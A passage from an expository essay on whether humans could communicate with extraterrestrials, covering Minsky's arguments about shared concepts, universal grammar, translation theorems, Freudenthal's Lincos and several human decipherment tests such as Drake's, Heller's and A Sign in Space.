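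Minsky explains this rigidity by the shortage of simple rules. There are only 2,046 strings of between one and ten binary digits, so at most 2,046 sets of rules can be that short. There are about 10³⁰ strings of a hundred digits. Nearly all long patterns therefore have no short rule behind them, and a small change to a pattern usually can't be produced by a similarly small change to its rule. The argument isn't conclusive, because "the old rule, with one exception" is often only a little longer than the old rule, though such exceptions tend to break the laws that make arithmetic useful. Minsky admits that he can't make the principle fully precise, because whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want them for.

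Sparseness partly solves the problem of readers who swap two meanings. Minsky considers the old worry that two people might use a word in the same way but mean different things by it. He replies that one of the two meanings will probably be vastly more complicated, so both people will have built the simpler one. This argument counts against a reader who takes "two" to mean three and reinterprets the plus sign to hide it, because that reader needs an extra step. But it doesn't help with swapping left and right, or the two square roots of −1, because neither reading is simpler.

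### From numbers to objects, causes and goals

Minsky worked out only the case of arithmetic, but he suspects that objects, causes and goals are islands of the same kind. His arguments for them are mostly about economy. If a scene has 50 features that can each be present or absent, they can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a quadrillion. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, it has to pick out groups of features that behave predictably, which Minsky calls objects. To change anything, it also has to learn which features its actions affect, which requires something like the idea of a cause.

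To explain goals, Minsky relied on the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. Their problem solver makes progress towards its goal by looking for actions that replace a serious difficulty with a lesser one. Minsky knew of no other method as simple and powerful, but he saw "no way to prove" that every intelligence must use it.

Nobody has done for causes or goals what Minsky and Bobrow did for counting. Even if all minds divide the world into objects, they may divide it differently. A creature that relied mainly on smell might treat a scent trail as one object where a human sees a series of places.

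Minsky also thinks the conclusion may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, while beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. With minds far beyond ours, he hopes to share at most whatever they still use to keep track of space and time. Even for less advanced minds, he expects sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in so many ways. If we accept all of these arguments, which he called very weak, we can expect intelligences to share numbers and perhaps a few very general ideas, but not the idea of cobalt.

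### One world, but perhaps not one science

The usual reason for expecting aliens to know about cobalt is that they live in the same universe. Carl Sagan thought a message would build on what both civilisations share, namely the natural world, science and mathematics. Philosophers call this the "one world, one science" argument. Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, replies that science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature, because their bodies, senses and societies influence what they investigate and how they think about it. He concludes that we must presume the science of remote aliens to be beyond our intellectual reach.

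Physicists can describe the same world with different concepts. To predict the flight of a ball, they can work out how forces change its velocity from moment to moment. They can also compare all the paths between the start and the finish and find the one that makes a quantity called the action stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path hardly affect the action. Both methods predict the same flight. A message about forces might still baffle a reader who knew only about actions, even if the sender and reader agreed on every observation and used the same notation for their equations. But physicists can derive one method from the other, and students learn both. Different concepts are therefore an obstacle to communication, but not always a permanent one, and Rescher's conclusion needs more support than the fact that concepts differ.

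The philosopher André Kukla suggested that there may be so many scientific truths that the ones aliens know and the ones we know don't overlap, even if their concepts are like ours. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) states his reasoning in terms of probability. Let *S* be the claim that the two sciences overlap and *X* the claim that they don't. They can't both be true, so *p*(*S*) + *p*(*X*) ≤ 1. Kukla thinks we have no idea how probable *X* is. If so, we have no right to be confident of *S*.

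This argument is convincing if all we know about the aliens is that they are intelligent. It is much less convincing if they can build a radio telescope, because they must then understand something about how radio waves behave. Kukla answers that a species could evolve a natural radio sense without knowing any physics. But *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* points out that having such a sense is different from being able to send and receive signals between stars.

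The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar goes further than Kukla. According to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he told a 2018 symposium that creatures with different senses and cognitive structures would not develop similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics. He may well be right about scientific theories, but he would have to explain what such creatures use instead of counting, and Minsky's failed attempts to find alternatives suggest that there are few.

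Animals on Earth provide some evidence, since they share a planet and much of their evolutionary history with us. In the collection that Vakoch and Punske edited, Con Slobodchikoff, who studies animal communication, observes that we have yet to decode any complex animal language. Some lost human languages also remain undeciphered. The parrot researcher Irene Pepperberg notes in Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?* that dogs explore the world by smell, bats and dolphins hear frequencies far above our range, and birds see ultraviolet light, so we can hardly guess how extraterrestrials would take in or send information.

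The comparison with animals is not entirely fair to Minsky, who would only expect to talk to creatures that learn to solve new, hard problems. Whales also aren't trying to make themselves clear to us, as the sender of an interstellar message presumably would be. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a shared environment is enough for communication.

The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, an organisation that designs messages for other stars, has moved between these positions. He told Scientific American that he used to think language irrelevant to alien contact, because human languages depend so much on our biology and history. In his introduction to NASA's collection on archaeology and interstellar communication, he wrote that its contributors raise doubts about how easy meaningful contact would be, which physical scientists may have overlooked. More recently,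 in David's *Will we ever be able to communicate with aliens?*, he suggested that language may be a more basic starting point than science, since humans had language long before science or mathematics.

### The dispute over universal grammar

Noam Chomsky has also changed his mind and become more hopeful. His theory of universal grammar holds that all human languages follow certain inborn principles, which is why children can learn to speak from so few examples. In 1983 he thought it highly likely that a Martian language would violate those principles, so that humans could study it only slowly, over generations, as they study physics.

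By 2020 Chomsky thought that Martian might be much like human language after all. *Rethinking universality* (Watumull and Chomsky, 2020) traces the core of grammar to one operation, Merge, which forms a set from two items: Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}. Merging "the" with "cat" gives {the, cat}, and merging that with "chased" gives {chased, {the, cat}}. Because Merge can apply to its own results, a finite vocabulary yields infinitely many sentences.

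They base their case on Minsky and Bobrow's experiment. They argue that counting is a form of Merge, since starting with a single item and merging repeatedly produces an endless series of nested sets that can serve as the numbers. An evolutionary search that finds counting should therefore also find something like Merge. They made the same case with Ian Roberts in Vakoch and Punske's collection.

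Universe Today compares this with the evolution of eyes. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but closely resemble each other, because the laws of optics allow only one good design for an animal that needs sharp vision. Chomsky now thinks the laws of computation leave similarly little choice about grammar. But octopuses and vertebrates also evolved complex brains separately, and those brains are laid out very differently. The argument works only if language is constrained as eyes are, rather than free to vary as brains are. We can't tell which is true, because we know of only one inhabited planet, with one species that talks.

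Many linguists doubt that even humans share a universal grammar. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, found little agreement about what it contains and considered the evidence for it very weak. *The Design Features of Extraterrestrial Language* treats language as part of general cognition. On that view, an alien language would probably resemble ours only to the extent that aliens think like us.

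Bridget Samuels and Jeffrey Punske take a middle position, looking for features that physical laws and the demands of processing information would impose on any language. Universe Today reports that they expect alien languages to combine small meaningful units into larger ones. They are less sure than Watumull that there would be nouns and verbs, because some linguists doubt that even human languages all have them. They also suspect that humans put one word after another partly because of our vocal anatomy, since signed languages depart from this. Their position seems the easiest to defend, but it gives less assurance that a message could be understood. Punske told David that other universal features of human language probably come from human cognition, so even with a shared core "the message might not be interpretable".

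A reader who shared our grammar would still have to work out how we turn sentence structures into signals, which linguists call externalization. The sentence "the dog chased the cat" has the structure {{the, dog}, {chased, {the, cat}}}, which takes four applications of Merge to build. A language can put the two parts of each merge in either order, so this structure can come out in 2⁴ = 16 word orders. One of them reads "the cat chased the dog", although the dog is still doing the chasing. A reader who assumed the wrong word order could therefore get a sensible message that reversed what happened.

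Word order is also easier to work out than the rest of a language. The reader has to find out whether the units are sounds, gestures, flashes or smells, where each one begins and ends, and which of them means "dog". According to Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull themselves expected externalization to be a greater obstacle than grammar. One reviewer of Vakoch and Punske's collection complained that the predicted similarities are too slight to help anyone recognise or analyse an alien language. That complaint seems fair for a reader who has only a radio signal.

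### Which parts of meaning might travel

In *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, McKenzie (2022) asks what a linguist could assume about the meanings of alien sentences. He starts from the idea that knowing what a sentence means is knowing its truth conditions, or what the world would have to be like for it to be true. A linguist can't directly compare two speakers' concepts of a cat, but can check whether they agree about which animals are cats. The same approach works for commands, since someone obeys "Get Maren some coffee" by making it true that they got Maren some coffee. McKenzie also expects aliens to have ways of referring to things, acts like asserting and asking, and probably words like "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking.

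McKenzie is more doubtful about vocabulary. Linguists who start work on an unfamiliar human language often ask for the words on a Swadesh list, which names things familiar to people everywhere. McKenzie took 25 words from it and estimated that about 20 would have a match in another human language, but that an alien could translate only a handful at first. "Grass", "hand" and "laugh" might mean nothing to it.

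Aliens may not separate things from events as we do. "Four thousand ships passed through the lock" can be true when one thousand ships each went through four times, because English speakers can count either ships or passages. Another species might not find the sentence ambiguous. McKenzie also wonders whether the meaning of an alien sentence would always come from the meanings of its parts. If it didn't, linguists would lose one of their most useful methods, changing one word to see how the meaning changes.

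The linguist Elin McCready questions the emphasis on truth. People also use language to tell jokes, write fiction, perform rituals and lie. She asked in Scientific American why everybody in the universe should use language, or anything like it, for the same purposes as us. This matters to a decipherer who looks for a reading that makes most of the sentences true. If the sentences were never statements, the reading that fits best could be entirely wrong.

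The objection is more serious for signals we overhear than for messages someone writes as a lesson. The author of a lesson in arithmetic can include only true sums. But the readers still have to guess that it is a lesson, and they may take it for a prayer if their own long, repetitive transmissions are usually prayers.

### When two sets of concepts can be translated

The arguments so far concern which ideas aliens are likely to have. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask instead what would guarantee that one mind's concept has a counterpart in another's. They are thinking of people from different cultures, and of humans and AI systems, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who the two parties are.

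Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment that covers two observable parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a hidden quantity that explains what they observe, and Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. The result involves these conditions.

- Agreement on observables. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in *X*₁ and *X*₂.
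- Mediation. For someone who knows the latent, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂. This has to hold for Alice's latent and for Bob's.
- Redundancy. Someone who sees only *X*₁ can work out Alice's latent, and so can someone who sees only *X*₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a "natural latent". Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice's latent is natural if and only if every latent Bob could use determines it.

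A die that may be loaded is rolled a thousand times. *X*₁ is the first 500 rolls and *X*₂ is the rest. The bias of the die is very nearly a natural latent, because either half gives about the same estimate of it, and for someone who knows the bias, the first half doesn't help predict the second. If Alice's concept is "the bias together with the name of the manufacturer", it still satisfies mediation, but nobody can infer the manufacturer's name from the rolls, and Bob may have no such concept.

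The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent as either *f*₁(*X*₁) or *f*₂(*X*₂). *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so these two results are too. But the results are equal, and a quantity is independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, suppose that any latent Bob could use determines Alice's. Bob can use *X*₁ itself, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so *X*₁ alone must determine Alice's latent. By the same reasoning, so must *X*₂ alone, and Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy.

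The result also holds when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another thousand times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where 1 bit would mean both sides were equally likely. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

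This is a more exact version of Minsky's hope, and it explains why temperature is a better candidate for a shared concept than most. Different chunks of a gas in equilibrium all give nearly the same temperature and are otherwise almost unrelated. But many parts of the world have no natural latent between them. Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂, which would be hard for creatures with different senses. Wentworth and Lorell point out that separately trained neural networks often arrive at similar internal representations, which is encouraging, but many of those networks learned from human text and pictures.

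The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that the two parties would still face the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. Even after matching the latents correctly, they can mix up the values. On the scale that Anders Celsius proposed in 1742, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100. Someone who mistook his readings for modern ones would have the right concept but confuse hot with cold.

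*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) sets out what an ideal translation between two people's languages would have to do. Such a translation exists exactly when both languages incompletely describe the same underlying set of possible situations. If one person is unaware of something the other refers to, part of the translation can be undefined.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, suggests that we can get round such gaps by borrowing words. He is replying to the philosopher Matti Eklund, who proposed that reality might have features that only a language structurally unlike any human one could properly present. If angels use the term "flurg", we can introduce a word *F* and stipulate that it refers to whatever they refer to by "flurg". Richardson argues that more elaborate borrowing could reproduce the structure of their language too, so human languages can represent anything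 that any language can. But we might lack the mental equipment to understand a sentence built this way directly, by thinking the thought itself when we hear it.

Someone can borrow a word without learning what it means. For example, the reader of a radio message can always introduce a term for "whatever the fourteenth symbol refers to" and still know no more about that symbol than before.

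## Messages built to teach themselves, and how human readers fared

People who design messages that teach their own language usually start with things a signal can show directly, such as three pulses, a tone that lasts two seconds or a change of wavelength. They use these to explain what comes next, since a sender can't point to a piece of cobalt by radio. Freudenthal's Lincos is an unusually thorough attempt to do this with words, and the Arecibo message is the best-known attempt to do it with pictures. Human readers have tried to decipher at least four test messages built on such ideas; some made no progress, and others worked out almost everything.

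### Lincos, from pulses to mechanics

The sounds of Lincos are radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths. Freudenthal didn't decide what most of the words should sound like and used code words for them in print. The first numbers are an exception. The word for "four" is four short pulses, so anyone who can count can understand it.

Freudenthal next imagines transmitting "•••• POF •• RIK ••••••" and "•• POF • RIK •••", hoping the reader will conclude that the new word POF means "plus" and the new word RIK means "equals". But both sentences are also true if POF means "equals" and RIK means "subtracted from", because 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. He therefore decided to put only one doubtful word in each sentence. "•••• RIK ••••" introduces "equals" by itself, and a reader who knows that word can then learn "plus", if we ignore stranger rules that would fit the same examples.

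Bassi works through the version in Freudenthal's 1960 book, which starts with "greater than" and "less than" and repeats each new sign in many true statements. Later lessons build on these.

- Numerals. Equations such as "••• = 11" and "•••• = 100" replace the pulses with binary numbers. Freudenthal avoided decimal numbers because aliens may not have ten fingers.
- Variables. After 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 and several more, the sender transmits 3 + A = A + 3. The reader should realise that A stands for any number.
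- Logic. The sender puts a new word between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, such as *x* + 2 = 7 and *x* = 5. This word means "implies".
- "And so on". One third in binary is 0.010101..., which never ends. Freudenthal used repeating fractions like this to teach the term that he considered the key to all mathematics.

Bassi points out that Freudenthal deliberately left out the axioms from which mathematicians derive arithmetic and taught arithmetic entirely by example. BBC Science Focus connects this with his opposition to schools teaching students to recite formulas without knowing what they were for. Shells and Pebbles treats as pivotal his relationship with intuitionism, Brouwer's view that mathematics consists of mental constructions, not symbols.

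The second chapter of Lincos is about time. The sender transmits a new word, a long tone, the word for "equals", another new word and a number. When the tone is twice as long, the number is twice as large. The reader can work out from enough of these sentences that the new words mean "duration" and "second", and measure how long a second is. A clock then ticks in the background for the rest of the transmission, so the sender can refer to past and future moments. To teach "happen", the sender makes a complicated noise between two ticks, then transmits a sentence containing the two times, the new word and a copy of the noise.

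The third chapter deals with human behaviour, but Lincos had no words yet for space or movement, so the characters could only talk. Freudenthal turned the chapter into a sort of radio play in which characters called Ha, Hi and Ho discuss mathematics, the only subject the reader knows. In one scene, which Bassi quotes, one character asks another for the *x* such that 4*x* = 10. The second answers 10/4, and the first replies with a new word, "Mal". The second tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again, then tries 5/2 and gets "Ben". Since 10/4 is correct but not in its lowest terms, the reader can tell that "Ben" and "Mal" express approval and disapproval rather than "true" and "false", for which Lincos already has words.

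From here Freudenthal goes on to introduce "know", "promise", "polite" and many other words. A character called Ba can observe events and make unintelligible sounds but can't speak or count, and the others classify Ba as an animal. By the end of the chapter, Ho can remark that it is harder to forget things you want to forget than things you don't.

In the fourth chapter, the characters acquire places and bodies. Ha and Hi perceive the same event at different times, so they must be in different places, and the distance between them is proportional to the delay. The reader still doesn't know how long a metre is, so Freudenthal transmits the speed of light. A reader who has learned the length of a second can work out how far light travels in that time, then divide by the number in the message to get the human unit of length. Newton's law of gravitation lets the reader work out the unit of mass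 in a similar way. The sender can then list the masses and orbits of the planets and say which one humans live on.

Freudenthal defines the metre for a reader who knows no human unit of length by sending a sample of time and relying on the reader's own physics for the rest. The solution to the Ozma problem similarly relies on the reader to experiment with their own cobalt.

### How much of Lincos might work

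In *Lincos, Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse, Part I*, a review for the US National Security Agency, Blum thought it "highly plausible" that a humanlike reader who knew our kind of mathematics could learn the first chapter. He expected the sentences about events to be harder. He also noted that a reader who doesn't understand the first few lessons won't understand anything that follows. He thought nobody had an objective way to test the language, partly because Freudenthal hadn't defined the problem very precisely.

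The dialogues require the most of the reader. Bassi observes that readers must realise that the events are fictional and follow them like an audience at a theatre. Missing this may not matter much at first, since a reader who mistook the dialogues for recordings of real people could still learn "says". But Ha keeps asking questions and then marking the answers, so Ha must already know the right ones. People who have been to school recognise this as teaching, but a reader whose species learns in some other way might wonder why Ha asks at all.

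The language also gets looser as it goes on. The mathematics can be understood almost without context, but the later conversations are full of abbreviations and approximate quotations that make sense only in their setting. Freudenthal accepted this because he wanted a language in which people could actually say things. He estimated that a volume of several hundred pages would teach only about two hundred words, apart from those of mathematics and logic. He planned a second volume with chapters on matter, the Earth and life, but Bassi presumes he never wrote it.

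### Pictures folded from a string of digits

A picture can convey its meaning much faster, if the reader thinks to look for one. As with the Arecibo message, the sender transmits a grid of black and white squares row by row as 1s and 0s, and the reader has to work out the row length. Suppose the message is 111010010010010. It has 15 digits, and 15 is 3 × 5, so there are only two ways to arrange it in a rectangle, apart from a single line.

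```
Rows of three     Rows of five
■■■               ■■■□■
□■□               □□■□□
□■□               ■□□■□
□■□
□■□
```

The rows of three make a clear shape, and the rows of five don't. The Arecibo message has 1,679 digits for the same reason. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the reader has only two rectangles to try. A message one digit longer would have had 40 possible widths, one for each divisor of 1,680.

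Drake and his colleagues transmitted the message on 16 November 1974 at a ceremony for the telescope's upgrade, according to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* (2024). The transmission lasted less than three minutes and will take about 25,000 years to reach its target, the star cluster M13. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* lists what the picture contains besides the drawings of DNA, a human being and the telescope. The numbers from one to ten are at the top and serve as a key to the numbers further down. The atomic numbers of the five elements in DNA and the formulas of its components come next. The solar system and the Earth's population are below these.

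Even the 15-digit picture can be misread. An English reader sees the letter T, but someone else could see a hammer or a table with one leg. Vakoch argued in a 2000 article that interstellar pictures in general depend on conventions, just as words do. He also said, in an interview quoted in Maximus and Me's *wisdom of week 8* (2017), that Drake's design reflected a bias towards vision. Busch adds in *How To Be Understood By Aliens* that some aliens might see in full three-dimensional volumes and not readily make sense of a flat array.

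Diagrams depend on convention more obviously than drawings do. Universe Today's *Communicating Across the Cosmos 4* describes a diagram in which circles stand for hydrogen atoms that give off radio waves of 21 centimetres, and this wavelength serves as the unit of length. The wavelength is the same everywhere, but drawing a hydrogen atom as a circle is a convention. Esposito and Fionda (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Interstellar Discourse on Fundamental Physical Structures*, try to avoid alphabets by writing physics with brackets and arrows, each drawn on a grid of 5 by 7 squares. They think this notation isn't necessarily tied to humans, though they admit they assume the reader has something like vision. But a reader would also have to learn that an arrow means a direction.

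Sonesson, in *Preparations for Discussing Constructivism with a Martian*, agrees that the designers of such pictures overrate how natural they are, but finds a "second-order naivety" in critics who treat pictures as mere convention. Human perception does not depend entirely on what a society teaches. In 1962 the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that a small child who had grown up with almost no pictures could recognise familiar objects in line drawings. This makes pictures a good way to communicate with humans who share no language. But the child could do this without lessons only because it had a human visual system, so the finding is little help in communicating with aliens.

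Some designers have combined words and pictures. The physicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas based the Cosmic Call messages, sent to several stars in 1999 and 2003, on Lincos but drew its symbols as small pictures. Busch and Reddick knew of no attempt to test either the Arecibo message or the Cosmic Call message they examined. However, Drake had tested an earlier picture.

### One reply from Green Bank

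In 1961 Drake held a conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Afterwards he posted the participants a string of 551 digits and asked them what it meant. Since 551 is 19 × 29, the digits can be arranged in a grid to form a picture, which includes a human figure, the solar system and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

Only one participant, the engineer Bernard Oliver, replied. He sent back his own binary string, which encoded a picture of a martini glass with an olive in it. Oliver had clearly found the grid, but BBC Science Focus reports that he had failed to interpret even the simple numbering scheme. Drake then tried the message on several Nobel laureates, who either gave up or got it wrong. One physicist thought the digits closely approximated the quantum numbers that describe the electrons in an iron atom.

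The physicist's mistake is more worrying than the failures, because the physicist found a detailed scientific meaning that Drake had never put there, and an alien who did the same would have nobody to correct them. But Drake later published the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers, and an electrical engineer in Brooklyn deciphered most of it. A whole civilisation could study a real message, so one success among many failures might be enough, if the others could tell which of the competing solutions was right.

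### Twelve hours with a pencil

Busch and Reddick tested a message written in a constructed language, without pictures. Busch wrote it in eight-digit words, using only the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. It contained about 75 kilobits of content, which he repeated about three times on average. He gave Reddick, a physicist at Stanford, a copy with 10 to 20% cut from the beginning, as if her telescope had found the signal late, and about 2% missing from the rest. The one hint he gave her was that the message wasn't a picture grid like earlier ones.

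Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper, and used search-and-replace to fill in each word she had deciphered. She first noticed that 00000000 and 00010000 were far more common than any other words and occurred in almost exactly equal numbers. The pair "00010000 00000000" was also common, but the reverse order never appeared. Brackets behave this way because every opening bracket needs a closing one, and ")(" appears wherever one statement ends and another begins, while "()" would be an empty statement. So 00000000 was an opening bracket and 00010000 a closing one.

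With the brackets in place, she could look at short statements like these.

| Line in the message | Reading |
|---|---|
| ( 10000003 01000001 10000003 ) | 3 = 3 |
| ( 10000000 01000001 20000000 ) | 0 = −0 |
| ( 10000001 01000100 20000001 ) | 1 ≠ −1 |
| ( 10000001 01000100 10000000 ) | 1 ≠ 0 |

Many lines have the same word on both sides of 01000001, which suggests that it means "equals". The words on either side of 01000100 always differ, which suggests "does not equal". The two examples in the table would also fit "is greater than", but the message also contains 870 ≠ 871, where the smaller number comes first. The second line has different words on either side of "equals", and comparing it with the third helps explain why. Together they show that a number beginning with 1 equals its counterpart beginning with 2 when the number is zero, but not when it is one. Positive and negative numbers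 behave the same way, which suggests that the 1 or 2 at the start marks the sign.

A reader who sees only true statements like 3 = 3 might take "=" to mean "is no greater than". The statements with "≠" leave much less room for such misreadings because they show where equality fails.

Busch then introduced variables, the arithmetic operations, fractions and the constants π and *e*. The message mistakenly gives *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but it also correctly gives *e*² as 7.38906, so a careful reader can discover the mistake. Because so many statements overlap, the message can remain readable despite some errors by its author and gaps in reception.

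### Why physics was harder than arithmetic

Reddick found the move to physics the hardest part. Busch began it with numbers that have no units, such as 1836.15267, the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's. Physicists get the same ratio whether they measure mass in kilograms or pounds, and aliens should get it too, although they may write it differently. Busch then used formulas to connect these numbers with the Planck units, a system of units for length, time, mass and other quantities that physicists derive from constants of nature.

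This was probably so hard for two reasons. First, nothing in the message shows that 1836.15267 has to do with protons, so the reader must already know the number and recognise it, whereas a reader who guesses that a word means "plus" can check the guess on the next sum. Second, the formulas break Freudenthal's rule of one doubtful word per sentence. For example, the Planck mass is given as the square root of *hc*/*G*, and a reader who meets this formula for the first time may know none of the four symbols, for the Planck mass, Planck's constant, the speed of light and the strength of gravity. The reader then has to find an interpretation that makes a whole group of formulas true together.

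Once Reddick had the units, she found the rest easy to understand. The message defined the proton, neutron and electron by their masses and charges, then built atoms from them and molecules from the atoms. She recognised the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water and used them to decipher that part faster than Busch had intended. The message then described an object with the mass, temperature and composition of the Sun, and eight smaller ones whose distances and orbital periods followed Kepler's third law. One of the smaller objects had an oxygen-rich atmosphere and an orbit that matched the changes in the signal's frequency, so it had to be the sender's planet.

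Reddick decoded all of this accurately in about twelve hours. The decoded text also lists "Life" and "Humanity" in the entry for Earth, with no further detail about either. An alien could see that these words are missing from the other planets' entries, but would have trouble working out what "Humanity" meant.

Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who each spent at most an hour on it. Three identified the brackets, and two of them also worked out "=", "≠" and the notation for whole numbers. Busch and Reddick acknowledge that an hour was too short to show how far the students could have got, but solving the early steps evidently didn't depend on one exceptional reader.

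For comparison, Reddick also tried a Cosmic Call message. She unfolded its pictures easily, just by changing the width of her text editor's window, but the message needed about 193 kilobits to convey roughly what Busch had conveyed in 75. Busch later tried test messages on astronomers, engineers, a historian and students, and found that people readily interpreted both kinds. Most of Drake's readers had missed the grid in his message, but Reddick had a text editor, and by 2009 folding a string at a prime number had become a convention, so scientists who knew the field expected interstellar messages to be grids.

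### Heller's seven pages

The astronomer René Heller posted his mock alien message on Twitter and Facebook on 26 April 2016 and invited anyone to decipher it. Its 1,902,341 digits (7 × 359 × 757) formed seven pages, each 359 squares wide and 757 high. The first page showed only a frame marking the page size. The second counted from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third listed the first 757 prime numbers. The remaining pages had pictures of a wave, an alien, a telescope and some astronomical objects, with two numbers at the top of each page.

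Heller used the radio signal itself as a ruler. He told readers that it had arrived at a frequency of about 452 megahertz, which means a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres. The first number above the wave was about 1.6368 × 10³⁴, and the first number above the alien was 6.048 × 10³⁴. If the first of these stands for the wavelength, the second stands for the alien's height:

66.3 cm × (6.048 × 10³⁴) / (1.6368 × 10³⁴) ≈ 245 cm

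Heller had expressed both lengths in a modified version of the Planck length. Some participants noticed that his unit was about 2.5 times the standard one, but most got the right answers anyway by comparing the numbers with the wavelength. The second number above the wave worked the same way and stood for the 50 years that the message had supposedly been travelling. Many people took it for the period of the wave, which Heller concedes would have been a more plausible choice.

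By 3 June Heller had received over 300 replies, including 66 correct solutions from 71 people. About half of the solutions were fully independent, and the others drew on public discussion. Most of the correct solutions arrived after 7 May, by which time someone had posted a spoiler on Reddit and Heller had published three hints. The hints gave the prime factors and revealed that the message was an image with seven pages.

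Heller also helped readers from the start by asking six questions, including how tall the aliens were and how long they lived. Someone who knows that the answer is a height will look for a body and a length. Heller admits that an experiment without such questions would be needed to show whether people naturally connect the numbers with the right properties of the things in the pictures. The first number on the seventh page stood for 0.26 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but he left open what this distance measured because he wanted to see how participants would interpret it.

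Heller hoped to reach people whose education was very different from his own, but the experiment wasn't much of a test across cultures. Most of the successful readers lived in Western Europe or on the east coast of North America, and none lived in Africa, China or India. Just over half had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate as their highest qualification, mostly in natural sciences. Two were still at school, so the puzzle didn't require advanced training.

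### A Sign in Space

The artist Daniela de Paulis organised a more elaborate rehearsal. In May 2023 the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars, transmitted a message she had designed with a small group of collaborators. Scientific American reported at the time that only three people knew what it meant. Radio observatories on Earth picked up the signal, and the organisers released the raw data to the public.

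An online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). They got an image of white dots on a black background, which they named the Starmap. Over the next year people proposed hundreds of ways to read it, including as braille, as Morse code and as instructions for folding paper. NewsNation's *Father-daughter team deciphers simulated message from space* reports that it wasn't clear whether the data was sound, text, calculations or video.

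Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter from the United States, found the solution on 7 June 2024. They treated the Starmap as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. The SETI Institute published Ken Chaffin's description of the method.

1. Divide the grid into blocks of two by two cells.
2. If a block contains exactly one dot, move the dot one corner anticlockwise. Leave every other block alone.
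3. Shift the boundaries of the blocks by one cell across and one down, and repeat.

A dot by itself moves in a small circle, but some groups of dots travel across the grid. The number of dots never changes, and turning them clockwise runs the process backwards. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the small molecules that make up proteins. In the Chaffins' simulation, the picture lasted for a single frame, about a tenth of a second. They had found the instruction in the message's header to move only single dots, but the solution still took them more than 3,000 hours, according to de Paulis (2025).

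In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, De Paulis quotes Ken Chaffin's explanation of the diagrams. Clusters of 1, 6, 7 or 8 dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, after their atomic numbers, and single and double lines between clusters stand for single and double bonds. Chaffin called this notation "universal (hopefully)" and said that what it showed was absolutely obvious to him and to a chemist friend. The atomic numbers would be the same for any chemist, but drawing bonds as lines is a habit of human chemists, and a reader without it might not have recognized the picture and might have run the simulation past it.

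There seems to be no agreed interpretation of the amino acids yet. ESA has described the interpretation as open, like that of any work of art, and mentioned both a recipe for destruction and a peaceful message as possibilities. In June 2025 de Paulis wrote that the Chaffins were still working on an interpretation. Readers may never agree on one, since she said in the Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* that she had wanted to foster multiple interpretations. The lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence that readers would fail to understand a sender who had something definite to say. But it does show that people can decode a message completely and still not know why anyone sent it.

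### What the readers already had

The four tests got about equally far if one looks only at the best readers, although those readers started with different amounts of help.

| Test | What readers knew at the start | Furthest grade of success |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | The 551 digits were a message | Oliver recovered the structure, and the engineer worked out most of the reference |
| Busch and Reddick | The message was not a picture grid | Reddick worked out the reference of nearly everything, and three students recovered part of the structure |
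| Heller | The frequency, the distance and six questions about the content | 66 solutions got the reference right |
| A Sign in Space | People had designed the signal for the public to decode | The Chaffins worked out the reference, but nobody has established what the sender meant |

None of the tests shows that readers could recognise a signal as artificial, the lowest grade, because everyone knew there was something to find. This knowledge matters for the later grades too, because someone who knows that a solution exists will keep going after a thousand failed attempts, as the Chaffins did, whereas an astronomer with a strange natural signal might reasonably stop.

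The tests by Busch, Reddick and Heller provide little evidence about the highest grade either. Their messages consisted almost entirely of facts about objects, so a reader who had identified the objects and quantities had understood most of the message. Heller thought of his message as a greeting card, but none of his six questions was about what the aliens wanted.

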